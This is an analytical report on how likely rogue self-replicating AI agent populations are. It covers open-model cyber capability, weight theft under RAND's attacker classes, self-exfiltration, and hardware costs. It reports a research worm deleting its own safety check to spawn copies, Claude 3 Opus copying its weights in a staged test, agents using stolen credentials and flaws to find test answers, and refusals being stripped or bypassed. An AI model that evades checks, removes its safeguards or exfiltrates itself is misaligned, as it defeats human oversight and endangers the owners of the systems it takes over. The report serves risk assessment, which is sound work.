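AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the network, where it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The contrast was bigger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the network. AISI cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they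 lost track of a long plan. It also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then narrowed the gap in July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

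That single success matters because completing such an attack had been very rare only a few months earlier. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that in April, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend.

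The gap was widest on well-protected software. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to develop working exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall, for partial progress, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most cyber-capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

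*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports a similar pattern. On one set of challenges, Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much better than GLM-5.2, which often completed the early stages but solved none of the challenges. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solutions. No comparable results appear to exist for GLM-5.3 or Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, two other strong open models of 2026, so the best open model may now do better than these results suggest.

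### Which safeguards survive

The filters, monitoring and account bans on a company's own servers stop applying once someone else runs the weights, whether downloaded or stolen. On the company's servers, the filters can be quite strict, though they don't catch everything. When Hintze asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a self-replicating program through the ordinary interface, Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but the same model had written every such program in the study while working as a coding agent.

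A copy of a model's weights keeps its trained refusals, but UK AISI writes that basic techniques can cheaply remove them from open-weight models. The same techniques should work on stolen weights, though a larger model would cost more to retrain. Often the refusals don't need to be removed. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but complied after being asked again a few times.

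Refusals can still slow a population down until someone removes them. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls from 33 to 15 percent and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19 to 7 percent, while Opus 4.6's falls only to about 73 percent. Refusals can also break a chain partway. Qwen3.5-122B never refused at the second hop but refused in 78 percent of runs at the third. However, one person would need to remove the refusals only once, because every later copy would inherit the altered weights.

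A more durable approach is to keep harmful material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. This protection would remain whether the weights were published or stolen. AISI describes early evidence that it can work but does not yet know how precisely. It seems better suited to blocking skills for biological weapons than skills for replication, which relies largely on ordinary programming and system administration.

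UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the safeguards that the companies run on their servers switched off, so the scores are a reasonable estimate of the capability a thief would get. Tests of the public versions would understate what the stolen frontier weights could do.

### What the tests leave out

**Finding targets.** Air and colleagues told the agent which machine to attack, and in AISI's network the attacker starts with access. A real population would have to search the internet for machines it can reach, break into and run a model on. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle at present. Stronger models should be better at searching, but a smaller model would have more machines to choose from.

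None of these tests had defenders who investigated and responded. On AISI's network, setting off an alarm has no consequences for the agent. Air and colleagues point out that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intruder. An agent might be detected sooner than that, because it has to move a very large file and keep expensive chips busy, whereas many human intruders try to avoid notice. But companies that work with AI do both every day, so their security teams might not notice.

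RepliBench includes simplified purchases and identity checks, but none of these experiments required an agent to earn enough to pay its own bills. An agent on rented machines would need money from the start, while one on hacked machines might not need it until the owners took the machines back.

**Surviving for months.** The chain across four machines lasted less than three hours. Over longer periods, small differences in reliability can become large ones. Suppose one model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and another 99 percent, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. Over 32 steps, the first succeeds 52 percent of the time and the second 72 percent. Over 320 steps, the figures are 0.2 and 4 percent, so the second model is about 25 times as likely to succeed.

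This example is too harsh in one respect, because agents can often recover from mistakes. A population can also survive many failures if other agents replace the ones it loses. Reliability over months matters most for tasks that are hard to repeat, such as running a business under one identity or keeping secret access to a network.

### How much the gap matters for survival

In the experiment by Air and colleagues, each success adds one agent (κ = 1), so under the growth condition the critical success rate equals the loss rate. If real conditions cut success rates to a tenth of those in the experiment and an attempt took an hour, the success rate would be about 3.3 percent per hour for Qwen3.6-27B and 8.1 percent for Opus 4.6.

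The Qwen population would then grow if defenders took more than about 21 hours to remove half of any group of agents, and the Opus 4.6 population would grow if they took more than about 8. Both populations would grow if defenders took several days, and neither would if they took an hour or two, so the stronger model would make a difference only in between. The factor of ten is invented, but for any factor that applies equally to both models, Opus 4.6 can withstand a loss rate about two and a half times as high as Qwen can.

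Harder targets widen this range considerably. The two best closed models fully took over AISI's network six or seven times as often as Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3 failed in all 41 attempts on the Chrome flaws, so the ratio there has no upper limit. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, but the best models succeeded about half the time. If a population had to rely on exploits this difficult, stolen frontier weights could sustain it at loss rates that no open model tested by July 2026 could come close to matching.

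A new population could start with the many poorly protected machines. An open-weight model is already capable enough to take these, so how quickly its copies are removed matters more than the skill gap between it and a stolen frontier model. The frontier model's advantage would grow as those machines ran out or their owners secured them.

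## How likely frontier weights are to be stolen

A frontier model's greater ability helps a rogue population only if somebody gets the weights out of the company that trained it, and nobody knows well how likely that is. By contrast, anyone can already download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and more releases will probably follow. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

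Attackers have good reason to try. RAND (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief skips that expense and pays only to run the result. Reselling access is a weaker motive, since a thief would struggle to match the original developer on price, as Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*

### Five classes of attacker

RAND also supplies the framework most people use to discuss the risk. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the resources behind a single operation.

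| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited skills | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading intelligence agencies, ordinary operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

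RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because stopping either takes a similar investment. The grouping is awkward because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but starts with access to sensitive systems.

Each class has a matching security level. A developer at SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but needs SL4 to stop an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, the developer also keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that the measures needed to stop the most capable states might take five years to develop.

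Nevo and colleagues then listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials such as passwords
- breaking the access-control system
- going around the access-control system
- attacks specific to AI software
- reaching private or isolated networks
- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people

*Securing AI Model Weights* scores how feasible 38 methods of theft are for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). At least 13 methods score 4 or 5 for criminal syndicates and insiders, and at least 28 do for top-priority state operations, but only two do for a professional hacker working alone. Some methods don't require a state's resources. Bribing an employee, for example, scores 4 both for syndicates and insiders (OC3) and for standard state operations (OC4). Placing an agent on the developer's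 staff scores 1 for a syndicate and 5 for a top-priority state operation.

The scoring is approximate. The report gives the number of methods available only to states as about a dozen in its summary and eight in a later chapter. The experts also disagreed most about the attackers of greatest concern. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

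The scores assume a target with only SL1 protection, and a method counts as successful if it takes the attacker one step closer to the weights. Most frontier developers should have better protection than SL1, and a real theft would usually need several steps, so the scores should not be read as chances of theft.

But each score covers only one operation, and attackers can try again. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, against targets of every kind. Suppose ten of those operations targeted AI developers and each had a 5 percent chance of getting the weights. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

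The scores also predate AI models that are good at finding unknown software flaws. RAND gave a lone professional a 2 for that skill and a syndicate a 4. With a strong model, a lone professional might now come closer to the syndicate's level. Developers can also use AI to find the flaws first, and they usually have better models, so the net effect is unclear.

### How well developers protect their weights

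Developers have reason not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders have to estimate. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 by about 2028. In her talk *Security* (May 2025), she estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were still much lower. She also said that weights were sometimes stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

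This is one person's informal estimate, and she presents it as such. Her work brings her into contact with the companies, but it also gives her a reason to emphasise how far they have to go. Still, the little public evidence points the same way. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy aimed to protect the company's strongest models from criminal groups, but not from state programmes that specifically target the company. That is roughly the aim of SL3, though the policy does not prove that Anthropic's defences achieve it.

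A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same five levels to the techniques behind AI models. It says the measures at the lower levels match good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". The upper two levels would force large changes in how a company works and might require government help.

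If Thiergart was right, a typical frontier developer in mid-2025 could stop lone hackers but could not count on stopping a syndicate or its own staff. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, because that level is not designed to defend against them. Developers have since had a year and a half to improve. RAND thought most of its urgent recommendations, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people reach them, would take about a year if a company prioritised them, so several developers have probably reached SL3 by now. SL4 is a bigger step, since it puts critical protections into hardware and may require changes to data centres.

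An average across developers can also mislead, because a thief needs to steal from only one of them. If five developers each had a 5 percent chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one did would be about 23 percent. If one of the five were careless and had a 20 percent chance, that figure would rise to about 35 percent. The stolen model might be only the second- or third-best in the world, but it could still be well ahead of the best open one.

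The size of the weights file looks like a weaker protection than it did in 2024. RAND assumed that frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes a transfer easier to notice or block, and its Security Level 4 (SL4) adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. A thief who compresses the weights has less to move. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) treats compression as a serious aid to attackers who try to smuggle weights out of a data centre. Heavy compression may reduce a model's abilities, so the thief could end up with a less capable model than the developer's.

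The other is confidential computing, which uses hardware to seal off data while a chip processes it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step in protecting weights. In November 2026, however, an attacker got into a server run by NEAR AI, a company that offers confidential computing. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the technology "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". The attacker could have watched users' requests, including confidential ones. Nothing suggests that weights were the target, but software that runs a model needs access to its weights, so a similar flaw at a frontier developer could put them at risk.

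### Losses that are not weight theft

News reports often describe an AI model as stolen when the weights never left the developer. Several kinds of loss are called theft, and most of them could not start a rogue population that the developer could not stop.

Someone may get unauthorised access to a model that still runs on its developer's servers. This seems to have happened to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, though the details come from a weak source, an automated trader's comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of …*. According to the comment, outsiders got access through a company called Mercor, and Anthropic said that nobody had stolen the weights. If the weights weren't stolen, Anthropic could end the access whenever it chose.

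Attackers may also take code, documents or ideas. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where staff discussed their work, but did not get the weights. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider such knowledge harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across code, conversations and people's memories, and a short description may be enough to pass it on. But a thief would still need the chips, data and staff to train a model, which rules out almost everyone except states and large companies.

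A rival can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies doing this, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, by the Reuters journalist Alper. Distillation affects how quickly open models catch up, but it produces a different and usually weaker model.

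### Cases in which weights got out

RAND wrote in 2024 that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which leaked within about a week of its release in 2023. The second came from the French company Mistral. In January 2024, an employee of one of its early-access customers leaked a compressed copy of an older model. The file was on a public site for a few days before Mistral's chief executive confirmed where it had come from.

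Meta and Mistral had both given their weights to outsiders, and each leak took only one recipient, with no break-in at the developer. The two cases are therefore limited evidence about today's strongest models, whose developers mostly keep the weights and sell access. But the same risk arises whenever another organisation runs a model on its own machines, because each extra holder adds staff and suppliers whom the developer does not supervise. RAND counts this arrangement as one of five settings in which developers need to protect weights.

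The clearest recent case involves Fireworks AI, a hosting company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, a well-known criminal group took account details and login secrets (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the second, intruders broke into a cloud provider that Fireworks used, reached its development machines and took datasets and "other AI-related data".

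The reports differ on whether the thieves got any models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the first breach exposed partially created models in some cases. Inc. Russia reports that the company's statement of 9 November listed model weights among the compromised data.

So criminals probably obtained somebody's weights. Nothing indicates that they were frontier weights, and given Fireworks' business, they were more likely customers' modified versions of models that anyone can download. But how the attackers got in is relevant to frontier developers. RAND's assessment scores attacks through an organisation's suppliers at 4 for OC3, and investors had valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July.

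There is no publicly confirmed case of someone breaking into a leading developer and taking a frontier model's weights. Alper, writing around the end of September 2026, also notes that few cases of weight theft by malicious actors are known.

### Thefts that stay hidden

The list of known thefts could be short because thefts are rare, or because capable thieves avoid notice and victims keep quiet. A theft becomes publicly known only if the developer discovers it and someone then discloses it.

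Intrusions often go unnoticed or are never made public. RAND reports that most intrusions by the more advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even ordinary intruders can go unnoticed at AI companies. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers stole users' prompts from three hosting firms for months. OpenAI's 2023 breach became public only in 2024.

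The absence of publicly known thefts is fairly good evidence that criminals have not been taking frontier weights, but weak evidence that states have not. To illustrate with invented numbers, if developers notice half of all state thefts and 30 percent of those become public, the public learns of 15 percent. Three state thefts would then all stay hidden about 61 percent of the time. Criminal thefts are easier to notice because criminals tend to demand a ransom, sell what they took or post it online. If 70 percent of criminal thefts became public, three would all stay hidden less than 3 percent of the time.

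This bias matters less for a rogue population than it seems, because a thief who can keep a theft secret for years is also more likely to keep the model under control. Hidden thefts therefore add more to the number of stolen models than to the number likely to escape control.

In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues in Congress demanded more detail from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but Casar said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had given as much detail as the members had asked for. Alper reports that Representative Ro Khanna then asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Full answers would allow a much better estimate than a count of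 announced thefts because they would show how often attackers try and how far they get, although they would still miss any attempts the companies failed to detect.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of weight theft are few and thinly supported. On 9 May 2026, a Manifold market put the chance of an announced theft before 2027 at 41 percent. A theft counts only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic states that it suffered a cyberattack and believes the attackers took the weights of at least one of its proprietary models. Secret thefts and thefts from other developers would not count, but an announced theft of a non-frontier model from one of these four would.

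Only 36 people or programs had traded in the market, betting a total of about 1,800 units of the site's play money. A single bet of 78 units moved the price from 43 to 40 percent. Two automated traders that bet against a theft estimated the probability at 18 and about 25 percent, and one noted that the market had run for two and a half years without a documented theft from a major laboratory.

That record supports a lower figure than the market's. By one simple rule, something that has not happened in T years has a t/(T + t) chance of happening in the next t years. With T = 2.5 and the nearly eight months then left in 2026, the chance is about 21 percent. The rule is crude and assumes a constant underlying rate, so someone who thought the danger was rising quickly could reasonably go higher. By mid-November, none of the four companies appeared to have announced such a theft. The rule then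 gives only about 4 percent for the rest of the year, so the 41 percent from May is out of date.

Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier …* covers leaks as well as thefts and runs until 2030, so a yes should be more likely than on Manifold's shorter, narrower question. Only six people had made a forecast by late December 2024, too few for their view to be strong evidence. *AI 2027* describes one possible course of events, in which China steals a frontier model in early 2027. It is sometimes cited as a forecast too, but it does not give the probability of that scenario.

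Any estimate of the yearly rate of theft for frontier models has to rest mostly on judgement. Between LLaMA's release in February 2023 and November 2026, nobody publicly confirmed a break-in that took frontier weights. The rule, applied to those three and three-quarter years, gives about a 21 percent chance of a first confirmed case in the following year. The true rate would be higher if states steal weights secretly or AI tools make attackers more capable, and lower if security improves.

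An annual chance of 10 to 33 percent seems defensible for a theft of frontier weights by anyone, whether the theft is known or hidden. Over three years, that gives a chance of about 27 to 70 percent of at least one theft. The range is wide because it is unclear from the evidence whether states have already stolen weights.

### Models that take their own weights

RAND's five classes describe human attackers, but a model could also exfiltrate its own weights. Thiergart argues that developers should treat their models as a new kind of insider threat. The comparison is apt because companies increasingly give AI agents access to internal code and computers, and an agent with that access would not have to bribe or deceive anyone to get inside.

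No case of self-exfiltration is publicly known, although models have shown some of the necessary skills. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the models in that incident used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems. Axios's *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) notes that they also used stolen credentials. Both methods are on RAND's list. But the models were looking for the answers to a test, and their weights stayed where they were. To escape for good, a model would also have to try to take its weights, reach the files, move them past any limits the developer had set, and find outside hardware that could run them.

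Most of the measures against human thieves would also hinder a model trying to steal its own weights. These include keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting how fast data can leave and requiring several people to approve access. The developer also has an advantage over the model that it lacks against a spy, because it can read much of what its AI agents do and switch them off.

Running many copies of a model could make it easier or harder for the model to steal its own weights. If one copy is inclined to take them, thousands of others probably are too, so there would be many attempts. The developer would also have many chances to catch one, and a single clear attempt would probably lead it to restrict all the other copies. The danger is greatest if the model can tell when people are watching, or if the first attempt works.

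Self-exfiltration probably adds little to the total chance that frontier weights get out, but it could add much more to the chance that they end up under nobody's control. A human thief normally wants to keep control of a stolen model, whereas a model that copies itself out may have no human holder from the start. For example, if the yearly chance of theft is 20 percent and one theft in twenty ends with the model outside anyone's control, then the yearly chance of theft leading to an uncontrolled frontier model is about 1 percent. A 1 percent yearly chance of self-exfiltration would add about as much, even though theft would be twenty times as common.

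## Who would launch the agents, and on what hardware

Model weights do nothing until someone uses them to run agents. Most people who might do so would want to keep the ability to stop the agents, because they want the agents to work for them. A download or theft therefore leads to a rogue population only if the launcher loses or gives up control and the agents can keep finding hardware big enough to run the model.

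### People who could launch an open model

Criminals have the most obvious motive. Crawley and Tanaka see a precedent in cryptojacking, in which hackers use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals already hijack devices with ordinary software. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* describes Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. An AI worm would have similar economics because, as Guan and colleagues point out, each further infection costs the attacker nothing once the worm runs on stolen computing power.

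A botnet earns a criminal money only while he controls it, so he has good reason to keep an off switch. He is more likely to lose control by accident than to give it up, for example if the police arrest him. Police can often cripple an ordinary botnet by seizing the servers that send it commands. A worm that runs its own model on the machines it infects doesn't need those servers, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that it might keep running after its attacker has gone. An arrest could then leave a criminal's agents running as a rogue population.

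States may prefer an open model when they want to deny involvement, since anyone could have downloaded the same file. Air and colleagues think state-aligned groups could use self-replicating agents to spy, evade sanctions and keep access to hacked systems while defenders try to shut them out. States can also misjudge how far their malware will spread. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017, reached companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

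Hobbyists and experimenters are less skilled but more willing to give up control of an agent, because they may want to see what it does alone. They no longer need much equipment or expertise. Air and colleagues used free coding harnesses and a single prompt, and their smaller models ran on one rented GPU. Some people already share ways to remove safeguards. *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS's survey of open models that strangers can reach over the internet, found at least 201 machines with a standard prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, though the machines' owners may not want the models to spread.

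Careless operators probably abandon far more agents than anyone else, but most of these will stop when a payment card expires or somebody turns off the computer. To keep running after that, an agent would have to earn money or take over other machines, and people seldom set an agent to do either and then forget about it.

The number of downloads therefore greatly overstates the number of chances for a rogue population to start. One can start only if the agents try to spread and their owner cannot or will not stop them. Criminals and states are more likely to launch agents that try to spread, while hobbyists are more likely to be unable or unwilling to stop them. Still, with thousands of possible launchers, there could be many attempts a year even if only a small share meet both conditions.

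### Cases so far

NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes Zhou and Freeman as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". In the closest real attacks, people were still in charge. Guan and colleagues cite hacking campaigns, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, that needed people for only four to six critical decisions each. The attackers used Anthropic's own service, so the company could cut off their access.

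The worm built by Guan and colleagues is the most complete example of malware that runs an open model. It used an unmodified 2025 model that fitted on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Whenever the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the model there, and copies on weaker machines used that GPU for their reasoning. If one GPU machine became overloaded or went offline, the copies switched to another. The worm reached up to seven generations in a week.

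The worm never left the isolated network, and iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reports that the University of Toronto is not releasing the prototype. But the experiment showed how someone who launches a worm like this might lose control of it. The researchers had included a check to stop copies from starting outside the test network. On some machines inside the network, a bug made the check fail and the new copy crashed. The parent worm found the file responsible, deleted the check and started the copy.

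The worm removed its safeguards while trying to fix a failed copy, though nobody had told it to remove them. The researchers' other barriers held because they were outside the machines the worm could control. A criminal who built an off switch into his agents would have no such barriers around other people's computers. If the switch interfered with copying, the agents might remove it, and every later copy would lack it too.

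There is much less evidence that agents can pay for their own computing, and the models in AISI's 2025 tests struggled even to keep the machines they had obtained. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a future model might scam people for computing credits. For now, hijacking machines looks like the more realistic way for agents to keep running after their owner's money runs out, because at least one worm has hijacked machines in a laboratory.

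### What thieves would do with frontier weights

A state that stole a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. If the developer found out, it could study its own model to work out what the thief could do, and the developer's government might retaliate. To run the stolen weights on hacked computers, the state would have to copy them there, where investigators or rival spies might find them. It would be safer to keep the weights in a government data centre and send only commands to the hacked machines. The agents would then stop if the state shut down the data centre.

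The state could still lose control of the model, for example if it broke out of the data centre or another thief stole it. Dangerous software has leaked from states before. The WannaCry worm, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017, relied on a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

A criminal gang that stole a model's weights could sell access while keeping the weights to itself, which would let it shut down any agents its customers launched. It could instead demand a ransom and threaten to publish the weights if the developer refused to pay, but that threat works only if the gang sometimes carries it out. If the gang sold copies, each buyer could leak or resell the model, and the gang could not stop the agents that buyers launched.

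An insider acting alone is the thief most likely to publish the weights. Someone who believes the public should have the model has no reason to keep it secret, and an individual may not have the hardware to run it. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both ended with the weights on public sites. An insider might instead sell the weights to a state or a rival company, which would probably keep them secret.

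The next table is based on judgement, because no public record shows how often each of these things happens. States are assumed to carry out most thefts, and an insider who works for a state or a gang counts as part of that state or gang. A theft "ends outside anyone's control" if the weights become public or running copies escape the holder.

| Thief | Thefts out of 100 | Chance a theft ends outside anyone's control | Expected number |
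|---|---|---|---|
| State | 70 | 1–5% | 0.7–3.5 |
| Criminal gang | 20 | 5–20% | 1–4 |
| Insider acting alone | 10 | 25–75% | 2.5–7.5 |
| Total | 100 | | about 4–15 |

Insiders account for a tenth of the thefts but at least half of those that end outside anyone's control, so the number that end this way depends heavily on how common insider theft is. If insiders carried out 20 of the 100 thefts and states 60, that number would rise to about 7 to 22. To prevent a rogue population, protecting models from a developer's own staff may matter more than protecting them from foreign spies, even if spies steal more models.

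Even after publication, somebody would have to launch the frontier model to start a population, and the possible launchers would be the same criminals, states and hobbyists as for any open model. They would also need software that can run it. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, agents installed vLLM, a free program that supports many published models but might not support a secret design until somebody adapted the program.

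A model that copied itself out would not need a human to launch it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control test. The researchers first trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. They also staged the opportunity, so the result shows that a model may try to copy itself out in some circumstances, but not that it could get out of a real data centre or find hardware to run on.

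### Memory and rent

A model must fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. The memory for the weights is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in two bytes (16 bits), but people can compress a model to one byte or half a byte (4 bits) per parameter, which usually makes it somewhat less capable. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B needs about 54 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte A100. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B took up 119 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter, and ran on two H100s. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter.

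Each agent also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Agents on the same GPUs can share one copy of the weights, so a server can run as many at once as its remaining memory can hold. The amount each agent needs depends on the model's design and the length of the text, but the table below assumes 5 gigabytes per agent for every model.

Air and colleagues give prices of $1 to $2 an hour for an A100 and $5 to $8 for two H100s. For larger models, the table assumes eight-GPU servers at the same price per H100. Leading developers don't disclose the sizes of their frontier models, so the last three rows cover a plausible range of sizes. The table counts a month as 730 hours.

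| Model | Weights | GPUs | Monthly rent for one copy | Agents per copy | What $10,000 a month supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 1 A100 | $730–$1,460 | 5 | 30–65 agents |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 2 H100s | $3,650–$5,840 | 8 | 8–16 agents |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 8 H100s | $14,600–$23,400 | 28 | 28 agents for 13–21 days |
| 2 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 16 H100s | $29,200–$46,700 | 56 | 56 agents for 6–10 days |
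| 5 trillion parameters | 2,500 GB | 40 H100s | $73,000–$116,800 | 140 | 140 agents for 3–4 days |

The smallest model supports the most agents, and its lead would be larger if it were compressed as heavily as the biggest ones. At half a byte per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B would leave room for 13 agents on each A100, so $10,000 would support 78 to 169. These counts don't account for speed, and because agents on the same GPUs share processing power, each one works more slowly when the server is full.

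Even a large model could be affordable per agent. To cover the rent, each Qwen3.6-27B agent in the table would have to earn 20 to 40 cents an hour, and each agent on the trillion-parameter model about 70 cents to $1.15, roughly three times as much. A frontier agent might well earn that if it could do better-paid work.

The cost of entry is a bigger problem for the frontier model. Its 28 agents share one server, so a single shutdown removes them all. Ten separate copies would protect a population from chance shutdowns early on, but they would cost $146,000 to $234,000 a month for the trillion-parameter model, compared with $7,300 to $14,600 for Qwen3.6-27B. RAND's budget of up to $1 million for a criminal syndicate's operation would pay for ten trillion-parameter copies for only four to seven months, leaving nothing for the theft.

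A state could pay these bills easily, and a successful gang could pay them for a while. But a population with no owner must pay them itself or move to hijacked machines. High rent therefore does little to stop a wealthy thief from starting agents, but it makes it harder for them to keep running after he loses control.

Some open models are expensive to run. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs about 372 gigabytes, so in practice it requires a server much like one for a trillion-parameter frontier model. Open release has a hardware advantage because launchers can choose from many model sizes, but smaller models are less capable. A thief may also have some choice, since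 developers train smaller models that they never release.

### Machines that agents could take over

Agents that hijack machines pay no rent, but they can run only on machines with enough hardware for their model. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that a public simulator, which Palisade built from its test results, projected 13,000 replicas within 12 hours for Opus. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as easy as those in the tests, and Palisade presents the number as an upper limit. Opus was installing Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two H100s per copy, so the replicas would occupy 26,000 H100s. Those chips would rent for $65,000 to $104,000 an hour at the prices above, and few owners would overlook a loss of that size for long.

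The world has many suitable GPUs. Guan and colleagues used two types from classes that have shipped in the millions over the past four years. Nobody knows how many of these agents could reach and break into, and Air and colleagues think the share of internet-facing servers with suitable GPUs is still small. If agents took over 1 percent of a million such GPUs, they would have 10,000, enough to run 10,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B or at most 1,250 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Each copy of the larger model needs eight closely connected GPUs, so the number in practice would be lower than 1,250.

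If each copy ran as many agents as in the table, the totals would be closer, at 50,000 agents for the small model and 35,000 for the large one. But the large model's agents would run in far fewer places, mostly data centres with professional staff. The small model could also run on single GPUs in offices, universities and homes.

The best public counts of reachable machines are for Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 open Ollama machines in 130 countries. A little over 30 percent of them were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

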